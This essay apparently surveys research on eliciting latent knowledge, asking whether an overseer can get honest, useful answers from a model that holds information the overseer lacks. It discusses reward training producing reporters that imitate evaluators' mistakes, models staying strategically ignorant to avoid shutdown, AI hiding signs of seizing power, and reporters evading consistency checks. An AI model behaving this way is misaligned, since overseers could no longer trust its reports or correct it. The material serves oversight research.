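The left side measures how much the model's observation would change the overseer's beliefs, and the right side measures how much it would change the outsider's. In the two-case example, before anyone has spoken, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0.

The proof first sorts the model's possible probabilities into narrow bands. If the two parties nearly agree, the overseer can usually guess the model's band, so learning it would hardly change the overseer's estimate. Once the band is known, the model's exact observation matters only for where the model's probability falls within it. Because the band is narrow, learning this would barely change the outsider's estimate, and by the condition it would change the overseer's no more than the outsider's. The overseer would therefore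 gain little from knowing everything the model knows.

The guarantee is weak. To ensure a typical error of no more than 0.1 in the probability, the two parties' figures would have to match to within about 0.00006. If they typically differ by more than about six percentage points, the bound guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and most pairs of substitutes will probably do far better.

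The theorem also covers information that only nearly meets the condition. If the inequality can fail by up to $\delta$ on average, the bound on the squared error rises by $\delta$, so a small amount of complementarity raises the bound only slightly. In the two-case example, $\delta$ is 1/4, which is the squared error of answering 0.5 when the truth is 0 or 1.

Squared error is a poor measure of disagreement about rare disasters. Frongillo and colleagues note that if one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another puts it at one in ten billion, their estimates are very close by this measure, although most people would call that a serious disagreement. The researchers prove similar theorems for other measures, including one that treats these two estimates as far apart.

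Kong and Schoenebeck reach a similar conclusion for any number of parties, with a proof short enough to give almost in full. They assume substitutes in their own sense, signals that are independent given the truth. Let $C$ be everything the parties have said so far, and suppose that no party's private information is now worth more than $\varepsilon$ bits by itself. For the model and the overseer,

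$$I(M,O;Y) - I(C;Y) = I(M,O;Y \mid C) \leq I(M;Y \mid C) + I(O;Y \mid C) \leq 2\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the information that the two have not yet combined. The equality holds because $M$ and $O$ together determine the conversation. The first inequality holds because signals that are independent given the truth never provide more information about it together than the sum of what each provides alone, and this remains true after any conversation. With $n$ parties the bound is $n\varepsilon$.

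For independent signals, the first inequality is reversed, so the bound can fail. In the two-case example, both terms on the right are 0 bits, while the information left uncombined is 1 bit. Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that independent signals remain independent given any conversation, so talking doesn't turn these complements into substitutes.

Even with substitutes, two matching figures do not always amount to agreement in the sense of these theorems. Suppose the model and the overseer each have one of the independent reports of theft from the earlier example, so both start at 80 per cent. An overseer who hears the model's figure should not stay at 80 per cent, because the two reports together raise the probability to 94 per cent. If the overseer updates and announces the new figure, the model will reach it too. In the two-case example, the figures also match, but updating does not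 change them.

An overseer could rely on these theorems only after establishing that its information and the model's are substitutes. This is hard for the overseer to establish alone, because it depends on how the overseer's facts relate to facts that only the model has. One unnoticed pair of complementary facts might be enough to make agreement between the two worthless.

### Asking about something else

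The obvious reply to the two-case example is that the owner asked the wrong question. If the owner asks which case the thief robbed, the honest model answers "the left one", and the owner knows whether the diamond is gone. The owner can also tell the model that the real diamond was on the left and ask whether it is gone.

This reply is correct and considerably narrows the problem. An honest model can still be useful when it and the overseer hold complementary information. But somebody has to know which fact to ask for or hand over, and a solution to ELK doesn't provide that knowledge.

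The two-case example is easy because each side has one fact and both know how the facts fit together. Suppose instead that the model's logs of a night at the museum contain several thousand door events. In one of them, a cleaner's badge opens the gallery at two in the morning, an hour when cleaners often work. The owner knows that this cleaner left the job a month ago. Anyone who had both facts would call the police. But if the owner asks whether anything suspicious happened, the model honestly answers no, and the owner has no particular reason to ask about badges, since people leave jobs all the time.

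In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that this sort of difficulty is normal. A comment by johnswentworth on that post adds that people overseeing a more intelligent system will not know which questions matter. Asking the system what to ask doesn't solve this, because the overseers would need the same missing knowledge to judge its reply.

The problem that johnswentworth attributes to a gap in intelligence can arise without one, as in the museum example. Even a helpful model can't pick out the badge event as important, because the event is important only given a fact the model lacks. Greater intelligence would help only by letting the model guess that the cleaner might have left.

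The overseer could ask the model what it would need to know. This works well in the two-case example, since a model that understands the situation can reply that everything depends on which case held the real diamond. In the museum example, though, the model would produce a very long list, starting with whether each person whose badge opened a door that night still works there.

William_S, another participant in the discussion, suggests rewarding an AI system for criticisms that make people unhappy with a proposed action. A critic trained this way might learn which kinds of facts tend to alarm overseers, such as staff entering at night, without knowing the particular fact that makes one of these alarming. William_S accepts that the critic might also learn to make good actions look bad, and that other methods would have to correct for this.

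An overseer who gives the model everything they know doesn't have to choose which question to ask. For example, an owner who gives the model the museum's staff records removes the problem with the badge. This is often sensible when the overseer's knowledge is in files, but it is harder when the knowledge is in people's heads. Frongillo and colleagues remark that two experts could always agree by telling each other everything they had ever learned, but that it would take years.

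Sometimes an overseer has to find the right question even when it holds no special facts. Forum discussions of ELK describe a plan that permanently replaces the SmartVault's camera footage with a simulation. The predictor only needs to forecast the footage, so it might stop tracking the real diamond and use the same part of its internal model for the simulated one. If the owner asked whether the diamond was in the vault, the predictor would answer yes, and in a sense it would not be hiding anything. The owner could discover the problem by asking whether anyone had tampered with the sensors. But if the plan built a second, cleverer AI to do the tampering, the owner might need to ask a further question, and this series of questions has no obvious end.

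### Whether a model's ignorance makes it safe

Some defenders of ELK would not be troubled by this. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked only that a model never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A model that meets this standard can still be wrong about things it doesn't know, but it also can't use those things to plot against its overseers. For example, a security model that doesn't know which case holds the real diamond can't deliberately arrange for a thief to take it.

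Honest answers are a good response to one fear about AI, that a system understands how its plan will hurt people and conceals it. How much they help depends partly on what counts as "the model". If developers train the SmartVault's planner and predictor separately, the planner may have information about its own plan that the predictor lacks, much as a plagiarist knows where an essay came from while its reader may not. An honest "I don't know" from the predictor is then no evidence about what the planner knows. Developers could reduce this gap by building both components on the same network, or by giving the reporter access to the planner's internal computations.

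Commenters on johnswentworth's post debate whether a system could do great harm without ever thinking about deceiving anyone. The commenter Buck considers this much less likely than deliberate deception. People will be looking for signs that an AI is seizing power, so if they miss them, the most natural explanation is that the AI hid them. Rohin Shah adds that as long as an AI runs on computers that people can switch off, it has to reject easy plans that would expose it, such as asking for more resources. It is hard to see how it would do this without some reasoning, now or during its training, about what people would notice.

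johnswentworth thinks an AI could be so much more capable than people that it would not need to consider their resistance, just as a skilled political operator can ignore a small protest in the wrong place. Buck agrees that this could happen if the AI were powerful enough, so they disagree mainly about how large the gap in power will be.

*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* (2025), a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a related argument, common in the AI industry, that an AI would have to think at least once that deceiving its operators would be useful, and that they could catch this thought. The page replies that people are currently bad at reading these thoughts. A simpler difficulty with complementary information is that the model may never think about deceiving its operators.

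In a comment, leogao distinguishes three ways an AI might cause a disaster: on purpose, as a side effect that it foresees but doesn't care about, or as a side effect that it doesn't foresee. ELK would help in the second case, because an honest system would admit the side effect when asked, but it wouldn't help in the third. Among the unforeseen disasters, leogao separates those that the AI could have predicted with more care from those that it would have caused even if it had tried its hardest to avoid harm. The latter seem to leogao basically unavoidable, and mostly outside the subject of alignment.

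When a model and its overseer hold complementary information, a disaster can be avoidable even though the model was not careless. The museum's model could not have worked out from its logs that the cleaner had left, however long it analyzed them. But the model and the owner together had enough information to predict the theft. Whether this counts as an alignment problem is partly a matter of definition, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a system safe by questioning it.

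How serious this problem is depends on the harm. Buck and Shah's argument is about AI systems seizing power, which probably requires knowing a good deal about the people who might resist. But a model can harm a patient without any such knowledge, by recommending a drug when only the doctor knows the patient is allergic to it. A model's ignorance is therefore better evidence against a planned takeover than against a serious accident.

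A model might also have reasons to stay ignorant. As leogao observes, a system that expects people to shut it down once they learn the consequences of its plans has an incentive to find plans whose harmful consequences it can't foresee. It could then answer every question honestly. This resembles the problem of strategic silence, in which a system with its own aims chooses what to disclose, but here the system chooses what to find out.

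### A stronger standard than honesty

If honesty is too weak a standard, an overseer might instead require answers that take account of everything that anyone involved knows. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) proposes a definition close to this, though it predates the 2021 account of ELK and has a different purpose. Christiano wanted to know whether teams of people with AI assistance could understand everything that a powerful AI system understands, and needed to define when one reasoner is better informed than another.

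Christiano rejects a natural definition of a better-informed reasoner as one with more accurate beliefs about every quantity, because even learning a true fact will make some beliefs less accurate. Suppose a person thinks the diamond is probably in the left case, but the owner has moved it. Learning that the thief robbed the left case will make that person mistakenly more confident that the diamond is gone.

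The definition that Christiano adopts is relative to a judge. Let $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ be the expectations of two reasoners and $\mathbb{E}$ those of the judge. The first reasoner *dominates* the second, from the judge's point of view, if for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two reasoners' beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\big].$$

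Whatever the judge learns about the two reasoners' beliefs, the judge's best estimate of $X$ is the estimate the judge expects the first reasoner to have. If the judge hears that the first reasoner's estimate is 10 and the second's is 20, the judge should estimate about 10, because the second reasoner's opinion adds nothing once the judge has the first's.

In the two-case example, neither the model nor the owner dominates the other. Take a judge who trusts both, and let $X$ be 1 if the real diamond is gone and 0 if it is safe. Suppose the judge learns that the model is sure the thief robbed the left case and that the owner is sure the diamond was in it. The judge's estimate of $X$ is then 1, while the model's and the owner's are still 0.5, so the equation fails whichever of them is the first reasoner. A third reasoner who knew both facts would dominate them both. This application to the example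 is not Christiano's, but it shows that dominance compares a model's answer with the beliefs of everyone whose knowledge matters, while honesty compares it only with the model's own beliefs.

A question-answering system is *ascription universal* if, for any computation, it can dominate every set of beliefs that someone might reasonably attribute to that computation, while using only slightly more computing power than the computation itself. Christiano has no precise account of which attributions are reasonable and calls this the most informal part of the definition.

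Christiano notes that a universal reasoner must know any facts the judge knows, so the choice of judge matters when the overseer has private knowledge. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Paul's point of view unless Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows. For the same reason, the security model can't meet the standard from the owner's point of view until it learns where the diamond was, no matter how honest it is or how much it knows about the robbery.

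Christiano accepts this as a limitation. Engineers at Google might believe that an AI system serves its users well, while a user who knows different things reasonably disagrees. The limitation is a bigger problem for methods that restrict what each person sees, perhaps to protect them from manipulation. Someone who sees only a small part of a problem can't use knowledge that only the whole problem would call to mind, so a team working this way may not be universal from the point of view the same person would have without the restriction. Christiano thinks the restricted point of view is probably good enough for safety, but admits that it is hard to say how anyone would check.

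Dominance is also a stronger condition than most overseers need, because the equation has to hold for every quantity $X$. An owner deciding whether to call the police needs it to hold only for the quantities that decision depends on. Even this weaker condition rules out the honest answer of 50 per cent, because an owner who learned what the model believed about the robbery would no longer accept that answer.

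## Why the overseer's feedback can train the model to imitate the overseer

Developers don't know how to guarantee that a model answers honestly, and honest answers may not be enough anyway. Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding a model for its answers can't ensure that it becomes honest, even if the overseer makes no mistakes during training. They don't discuss overseers who use private information to grade answers, but their framework helps work out what a model can learn from such feedback.

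### A diagram of the training problem

A model that judges whether code is correct illustrates the problem. A human engineer labels some code, and the model earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the engineer's label. The developers hope that the model will also give accurate answers about code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

The causal influence diagram has four main variables: whether the code is correct ($Y$), the engineer's verdict ($E$), the model's answer ($D$) and the reward ($U$), which depends only on $D$ and $E$. An arrow runs from $Y$ to $E$ when the code is simple enough for the engineer to see whether it works. When the bugs are subtle, $Y$ is latent for the engineer, who has to guess.

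Moving from simple code to subtle code is a distributional shift, which gives some variables in the diagram new probabilities and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every possible distribution, including those absent from training. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy for each one earns the highest possible expected reward.

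A *training strategy* consists of a reward function, a procedure for collecting data and a learning algorithm. Developers choose all three, but the reward can depend only on variables they observe, and the data can come only from distributions available to them. They can't train the model on correctly labelled examples of bugs that nobody can find.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

If the engineer labels every piece of training code correctly, a model whose goal is to report whether the code works will give the same answers in training as one whose goal is to give the engineer's answer. The training environment is *ambiguous* between these two goals, because the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The two goals lead to different answers only on code that the engineer misjudges.

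A general lemma applies here. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, and in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for the other goal is very bad for the intended one. If the training strategy might produce any of the agents that are robustly capable in training, it might produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly under every distribution. Because the training environment is ambiguous, this agent also earns the highest possible reward in training, so training doesn't rule it out. Outside training, it does very badly by the intended standard.

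The impossibility theorem (Theorem 5.2) applies this lemma to honesty. Here the wrong goal is to match the evaluator, and an agent that pursues it is an "evaluation simulator". This term generalizes "human simulator" to include cases where the evaluator is another AI system. The theorem requires only that the evaluator is always right in training and wrong under at least one distribution outside it. Any real evaluator would presumably meet the second condition.

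The theorem formalizes Christiano and colleagues' point about flawless labels and extends it to every strategy that rewards answers in this way. It shows that developers can't rule out a simulator, but not how likely one is.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The situation is worse if the evaluator makes what Friedl and colleagues call "learnable" mistakes during training. Let $o$ be everything the model observes when it answers. The mistakes are learnable if, for some question and some training distribution,

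$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o).$$

Theorem 5.1 states that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An agent that told the truth would lose reward on questions where the two guesses differ, so it wouldn't be robustly capable.

For example, suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of timing bug 70 per cent of the time, and the model can recognise the bug. Calling such code correct earns an average reward of 0.7, while the honest answer earns 0.3. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 30 per cent of the time, the honest answer would earn more. Occasional careless errors that the model can't predict are therefore much less harmful than a consistent blind spot.

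*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which something similar happened. Human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand for merely moving in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

### How much the assumptions matter

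The most important assumption behind the impossibility theorem is that training has no bias between agents that perform equally well. In practice, gradient descent tends to find some solutions rather than others, and developers can change these tendencies with regularisers, which penalise features such as complexity. A strong enough bias towards direct translation could produce an honest model despite the ambiguity.

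This is a good reply, but developers would have to do more research before it could reassure them. Friedl and colleagues define indifference in terms of what might happen "for all the developers know". A training process could therefore be strongly biased towards honesty, or biased towards simulation, and still fall under the theorem if nobody knew about the bias.

An inductive bias (a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) could also help with mistaken labels. The result about learnable mistakes covers only agents that earn the maximum reward, and a real model might stay honest even if that earned it slightly less. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a method reliably produced the honest reporter from perfect data, it would also do so from data with few enough errors. If it needed only 10,000 examples, it could tolerate an error rate well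 below 1 in 10,000.

They also suggest a more forgiving score, which penalises an answer only if the labeller is confident that some alternative is better. An honest model would then not be penalised when the labeller was unsure, and other AI systems could point out reasons for doubt. But few probabilities are unambiguously wrong. If the diamond stays in the vault, it is not obvious that the labeller should penalise a reporter that gave this a 10 per cent chance. They think a more careful treatment of probabilities can solve this.

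Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about data errors and consider inductive bias the more fundamental obstacle. They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects data errors to be a serious problem for sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels will always model the person who produces them. The two impossibility results correspond roughly to these two worries.

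The theorem also assumes that feedback depends only on the model's answers and on what the evaluator observes in the environment. It does not cover feedback based on the model's internal computations, and Friedl and colleagues list such feedback as a direction for future work. Whether it would avoid the problem depends on how well people can interpret those computations. If "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internal state, researchers still have to decide which of many possible interpretations is right.

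The other simplifications mostly make honesty easier to train, so a proof that training can fail even with them is more convincing. They assume that the model and its overseers share the same variables, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, though not full information.

The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the model's answer affect nothing else that the reward depends on. This condition would fail if the engineer ran extra tests whenever the model called a piece of code broken. The impossibility theorem for perfect feedback doesn't need this condition.

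### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a model is capable enough and is "in a position to correctly guess" the answer, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones (Theorem 4.1). In that case, developers who could reward true answers would also be rewarding honest ones.

The condition is stronger than its name suggests, because it requires the most likely answer to be true with probability 1 whatever the model observes. The paper shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the observations determine the answer.

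The theorem builds on an earlier result that agents performing well under enough different distributions must have learned an accurate model of their environment. If an accurate model gives the true answer a probability of 1, a slightly inaccurate one will give it more than 0.5, so the agent's best guess will be true.

Complementary information breaks the condition. Although the paper does not draw this conclusion, it follows from an inequality. Let $M$ be everything the model observes and $O$ what only the overseer knows. Then

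$$I(O;Y \mid M) \leq H(Y \mid M).$$

The left side is what the overseer's information would add for someone who already has the model's, and the right side is the model's remaining uncertainty. If the model's observations settle the question, the right side is zero, so the overseer has nothing to add. The model therefore can't be certain of the answer when the two hold complementary information, even in the broad sense, so the condition is a formal version of the usual assumption that the model has all the relevant information.

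In one version of the two-case example, the diamond is on the left with probability 0.8, so the model's best guess is wrong one night in five, however capable the model is. Rewarding true answers would still encourage honesty, because the model's honest best guess is the answer most likely to be true. Friedl and colleagues make this point with their example of a football referee. If an infallible video check decides the reward, the referee does best by following the linesmen.

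However, the overseer loses a way to test for honesty. If the theorem's conditions hold, a false answer from a sufficiently capable model shows that the model is dishonest. Without them, the overseer can't tell whether the model concealed what it knew or lacked a fact. If the security model made an error, its owner would need to work out what it could have known before accusing it of dishonesty.

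### Labels that depend on the overseer's private information

This extension of the two-case example illustrates what happens when an overseer uses private information to grade answers, but it is not a result from the ELK literature. Each day the owner tosses a fair coin to decide which case gets the real diamond ($O$). Each night a thief robs one of the cases ($M$), and a camera shows one case being robbed ($C$), usually the right one. The model's internal state represents both $M$ and $C$. In the morning, the owner watches the footage, recalls where the diamond was, and labels it "gone" if $C = O$ and "safe" otherwise.

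Suppose nobody tells the reporter where the diamond was. Given everything the reporter can read from the model, the diamond is equally likely to have been in either case, so any rule for answering "gone" or "safe" will be right half the time. More labels don't help, because each day's coin toss is independent of the others. If the owner scores probabilities instead of single answers, the reporter will learn to answer 50 per cent every time.

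The reporter can't imitate the owner either, since the owner's verdict depends on a fact the reporter lacks. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer 50 per cent, so the feedback can't favour one over the other. The owner is protected from a convincing simulator only because the reporter's answers are useless.

Researchers who train agents to imitate better-informed teachers call this problem the imitation gap. In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the goal is at one end of a line. The teacher can see which end, but the student can see only nearby squares. The student would do best to pick a direction and walk until the end comes into view. Imitation instead teaches it to go left and right with equal probability, because imitation averages over what the teacher knew. Similarly, a reporter trained on the owner's verdicts learns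 to answer 50 per cent, when it would be more useful to ask where the diamond was.

According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on making teachers' policies easier for students to copy, there is no such gap if the teacher's action is independent of the teacher's observations given the student's observations. The owner's labels don't meet this condition, because they depend on $O$ even when $M$ and $C$ are known.

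There is an exception if the hidden fact stays the same for long enough. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a student can eventually match a better-informed expert if its history of interactions reveals the missing information. If the owner always kept the diamond in the same case, a single reliable label would reveal which one. For example, a label of "gone" after a robbery on the left would mean the diamond was on the left. But a reporter that learned the diamond's location as a fixed fact would give wrong answers once the owner moved it.

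Another remedy is to make the teacher rely less on private information. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which trains language-model agents on feedback from a better-informed AI, says that a teacher who uses more private information performs better but is harder to copy. Its solution is a teacher that stays close to what a student without the information could do. The owner could similarly label which case the thief robbed instead of whether the diamond is gone. The model can learn to identify the robbed case, and the owner can work out from that whether the diamond is gone.

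### What changes when the overseer discloses the fact

Now suppose the owner tells the reporter each night where the diamond was. $M$ and $O$ together determine the answer, so the condition for honest answers to be true is met again. The direct translator answers "gone" if $M = O$, and the human simulator answers "gone" if $C = O$. The table shows their answers when the diamond was on the left.

| Case the thief robbed | Case the camera shows as robbed | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
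|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Right | Right | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Left | Right | Gone | Gone | Safe |
| Right | Left | Safe | Safe | Gone |

The simulator and the direct translator agree whenever the camera is right and give opposite answers whenever it is wrong. If the camera is right on every training night, the owner's labels can't distinguish them, as in the theorem about perfect feedback. If it is wrong on 2 per cent of training nights and the owner trusts it, the simulator matches every label while the direct translator matches only 98 per cent. The model can learn the owner's mistakes because it represents both what happened and what the camera showed.

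Disclosure therefore makes a correct answer possible, but it also gives the simulator the input it was missing. The owner can't avoid this by keeping the diamond's location secret and asking only which case the thief robbed. The labels for that question also come from the camera, so a simulator could learn to report $C$ instead of $M$ without any information about the diamond.

The two reporters can also differ without disclosure if the model has a hint. Suppose the model knows there is an 80 per cent chance that the diamond is on the left. The thief robs the right, but the camera shows a robbery on the left. The direct translator gives a 20 per cent chance that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator gives 80 per cent.

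Some private information might make honesty easier to train. Suppose the owner has a hidden scale under each case and uses it to correct the labels when the camera is wrong. A reporter that copied conclusions from the footage would then lose reward, while the direct translator would not. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to train some reporters on data that the predictor has not seen, so that the predictor can't reliably predict what the evaluators can detect.

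A more sophisticated simulator could use the model's knowledge of the robbery to predict what the hidden scale would show. Its answers would remain correct until something made the scale read wrong too. The impossibility theorem still applies, because it allows the simulator to use everything the model knows to predict the evaluator's verdict. But the owner has made imitation harder, and the simulator now gives the right answer in more situations.

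### Modelling what the overseer believed

Lang and Forré propose a different way to use mistaken feedback. They treat an evaluator's score as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened, rather than what actually happened. If people praised the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, we can infer that they like grasping, and training can then reward real grasps.

Their aim is to learn what people value, which is not quite the same as getting a model to report facts. They assume that an evaluator cares about a set of features, each with an unknown value $r_k$. Let $f_k(x)$ be how strongly feature $k$ is present in an episode $x$, and $b_k(x)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. The true worth of the episode and the evaluator's score are then

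$$G(x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\,r_k, \qquad S(x) = \sum_k b_k(x)\,r_k.$$

If developers know $f$ and $b$, they can use the scores to solve for the values $r_k$ and then work out what each episode is really worth. But more than one set of values may fit the scores.

Suppose an engineer cares about four features of code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The engineer scores several blocks of code but misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the engineer never believes a vulnerability is present, the scores carry no information about how bad one would be. They are consistent with the engineer liking vulnerabilities, so training could reward the model for adding them.

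In this example, developers can solve the problem by adding a block in which the engineer does notice a vulnerability. If this block otherwise has the same features as the misread one, the difference between their scores is the value of a vulnerability. For instance, if the new block scores −4 and the misread block scores 1, the value is −5. Developers can then correct the misread block's score to −4, even though the engineer still thinks that block is fine.

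More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the scored episodes. This requires the evaluator to recognise each kind of possible problem at least some of the time, which is much less demanding than catching every instance. When nothing else is known about the evaluator's values, the weighted-sum condition is also necessary.

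An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), studied evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. It found that even when we know exactly what the evaluators can see, their feedback may fit several incompatible accounts of what they want, and that no learning algorithm can generally choose the right one without further assumptions. However, modelling the evaluators' limited view improved performance in a proof of concept.

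Nobody has an exact description of what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré suggest approximating the true features with a capable AI model's internal representations, and the evaluator's beliefs with a modified version of the same model. The modified version might be an earlier training checkpoint, which could share some of the evaluator's blind spots, or a model prompted to think like a typical evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, partly because a prompt might change what a model writes without changing its internal representations.

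Even a mistaken label can reveal the overseer's private information if the model interprets it correctly. Suppose the diamond is on the left and the thief robs the right case, but the camera shows a robbery on the left, so the owner labels the night "gone". A model that takes the label as true will conclude that the diamond was on the right, in the case the thief robbed. But a model that knows the owner trusted the camera will conclude that the diamond was on the left and is therefore safe.

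The model learns this only after the owner labels the night, so the information helps with later questions only if the diamond stays where it is. The model must also know which evidence the owner used. If the owner had a scale hidden from the model, the same label could mean something else. Lang and Forré leave the case in which evaluators have information hidden from the learned system to future work.

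## Proposals for changing how the reporter is trained

The impossibility theorem covers training that rewards a reporter only for its answers. Developers can also look for better labels, or add terms to the training objective that depend on how the reporter computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues examined both approaches in 2021, and a prize contest drew nearly two hundred more proposals the next year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the contest, found a counterexample to every main family of proposals. These proposals were not designed for complementary information, so their behaviour on the two-case example has to be inferred from their training rules.

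### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the people might reason about the world. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that the method might produce instead. The builder may object that the case is implausible, or ask for details until a contradiction appears. If these challenges fail, the builder has to change the method.

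Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in even one unlikely case, because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. This approach is also fast, since they can reject many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

A wrong answer counts as a counterexample only if the model understood the question, the answer was unambiguously wrong, and the model knew that it was wrong. A wrong answer about whether the diamond is still there would qualify if someone had swapped it for a fake, but not if its atoms had been replaced one by one over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same diamond.

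The requirement that the model knew better also excludes failures caused by complementary information. If the security model answers "safe" because it doesn't know where the owner put the diamond, the breaker can't use the mistake. A training method could therefore win the game and still give the owner an answer of 50 per cent.

### Better-informed labellers

One way to improve the labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will lose reward, but one that checks for all hundred flaws will match the operator's labels. That reporter will still miss an attack that depends on physics no person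 understands.

In the two-case example, a friend of the owner could play the thief, disguise some of the robberies and write the labels. If the owner tells the reporter where the diamond was, these labels penalise a reporter that relies on the footage, but not one that checks for every disguise a person could invent. If the owner keeps the location secret, the reporter still outputs 50 per cent, however good the labels are.

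AI assistants could help the labellers understand more, for example by running experiments or debating each other. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than anyone would need to explain it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the model without safeguards, so people would run out of computing power before they understood everything the predictor does.

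Assistants are more useful in the two-case example than the counterexample suggests. If they can show the owner which case the thief robbed, the owner can combine this with the diamond's location and reach the pooled answer without a reporter. The owner learns the model's fact, so nobody has to work out how to give the owner's fact to the model.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, would have people adopt the model's picture of the world. It searches for the change to a person's Bayes net that would let them, with AI help, make the best forecasts. People then label the data using the improved net. But the best net for forecasting may have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict the footage perfectly without knowing how to answer the question.

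This would be especially awkward for an owner with private information, who knows that the real diamond was on the left but might have no place to enter that fact in the new net. Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right correspondence between the two pictures given a few years to study them. A training method would need a way to test for that correspondence.

### Penalties on the reporter

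These difficulties led Christiano and colleagues to consider penalties. If $R$ is the reporter, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss for } R\text{'s answers}\big] + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(R),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With flawless labels, the penalty decides between the direct translator and the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) told entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that the objective should depend on the model's structure.

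In the two-case example, most penalties do not help while the diamond's location is secret, because a reporter that always answers 50 per cent has the best attainable loss. It is also extremely simple and fast, uses nothing from the predictor and is always consistent. The penalties can favour honesty only once the owner discloses the location or asks which case the thief robbed.

**Complexity.** The training rule might penalise the size of the reporter's parameters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. But these definitions get longer as the predictor represents the world in more detail, while the simulator's model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor tracks atoms, for example, the translator needs a complicated rule for recognising a person.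 Similarly, if the security model's knowledge of the robbery is scattered over millions of variables, reading the answer off the footage may be simpler than translating that knowledge.

**Computation time.** Penalizing computation time might favor the translator, which can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, over the simulator, which must reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer one question. But if a person's reasoning is easy to imitate, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than their earlier ones, because someone might design questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator. The question in the two-case example is easy for a simulator, since it takes almost no work to see which case the camera shows as robbed.

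**Dependence on what people would see.** The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last, so the training rule can penalize a reporter that relies on the footage for every step of a long computation. The direct translator needs only the steps by which the predictor infers that the thief took the diamond.

A careful thief defeats this penalty by tampering with the camera first and stealing only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether a theft will happen. In the two-case example, the thief might rig the camera to show a robbery on the right, and only then choose a case. The human simulator can answer once the camera is rigged, but the direct translator has to wait for the thief's choice.

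A person could check a reporter for inconsistency by comparing its answers across many situations. Suppose the vault stops a robber about 1 per cent of the time and tampers with its camera about 1 per cent of the time. Some plans share a feature that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, but corrupts the camera 49 per cent of the time. The diamond then looks safe in about half of these plans.

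A human simulator doesn't know what the feature does. It attributes about half of the safe-looking outcomes to tampering and half to a successful defence, and almost none to both. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of the plans and a successful defence in 1 per cent, with no relation between them. People might notice the simulator's strange pattern without understanding the attack. But a more sophisticated reporter could predict which patterns would look strange and adjust its answers to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this counterexample far from watertight.

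The owner could run a similar check. If the camera freezes on a picture of a robbed left case whenever the power dips, the human simulator will report a robbery on the left after every dip. The owner might find that pattern suspicious. However, a reporter could evade this check by varying its answers after power dips, still without reporting what happened.

One proposal is to penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and would produce nonsense with another, whereas a human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. In practice, the training rule would apply the penalty by searching for a simpler predictor that also fits the reporter's answers. A human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising a few facts about its own predictor and giving absurd answers if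 they don't hold. This requires little memorisation if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation built on a few physical laws might.

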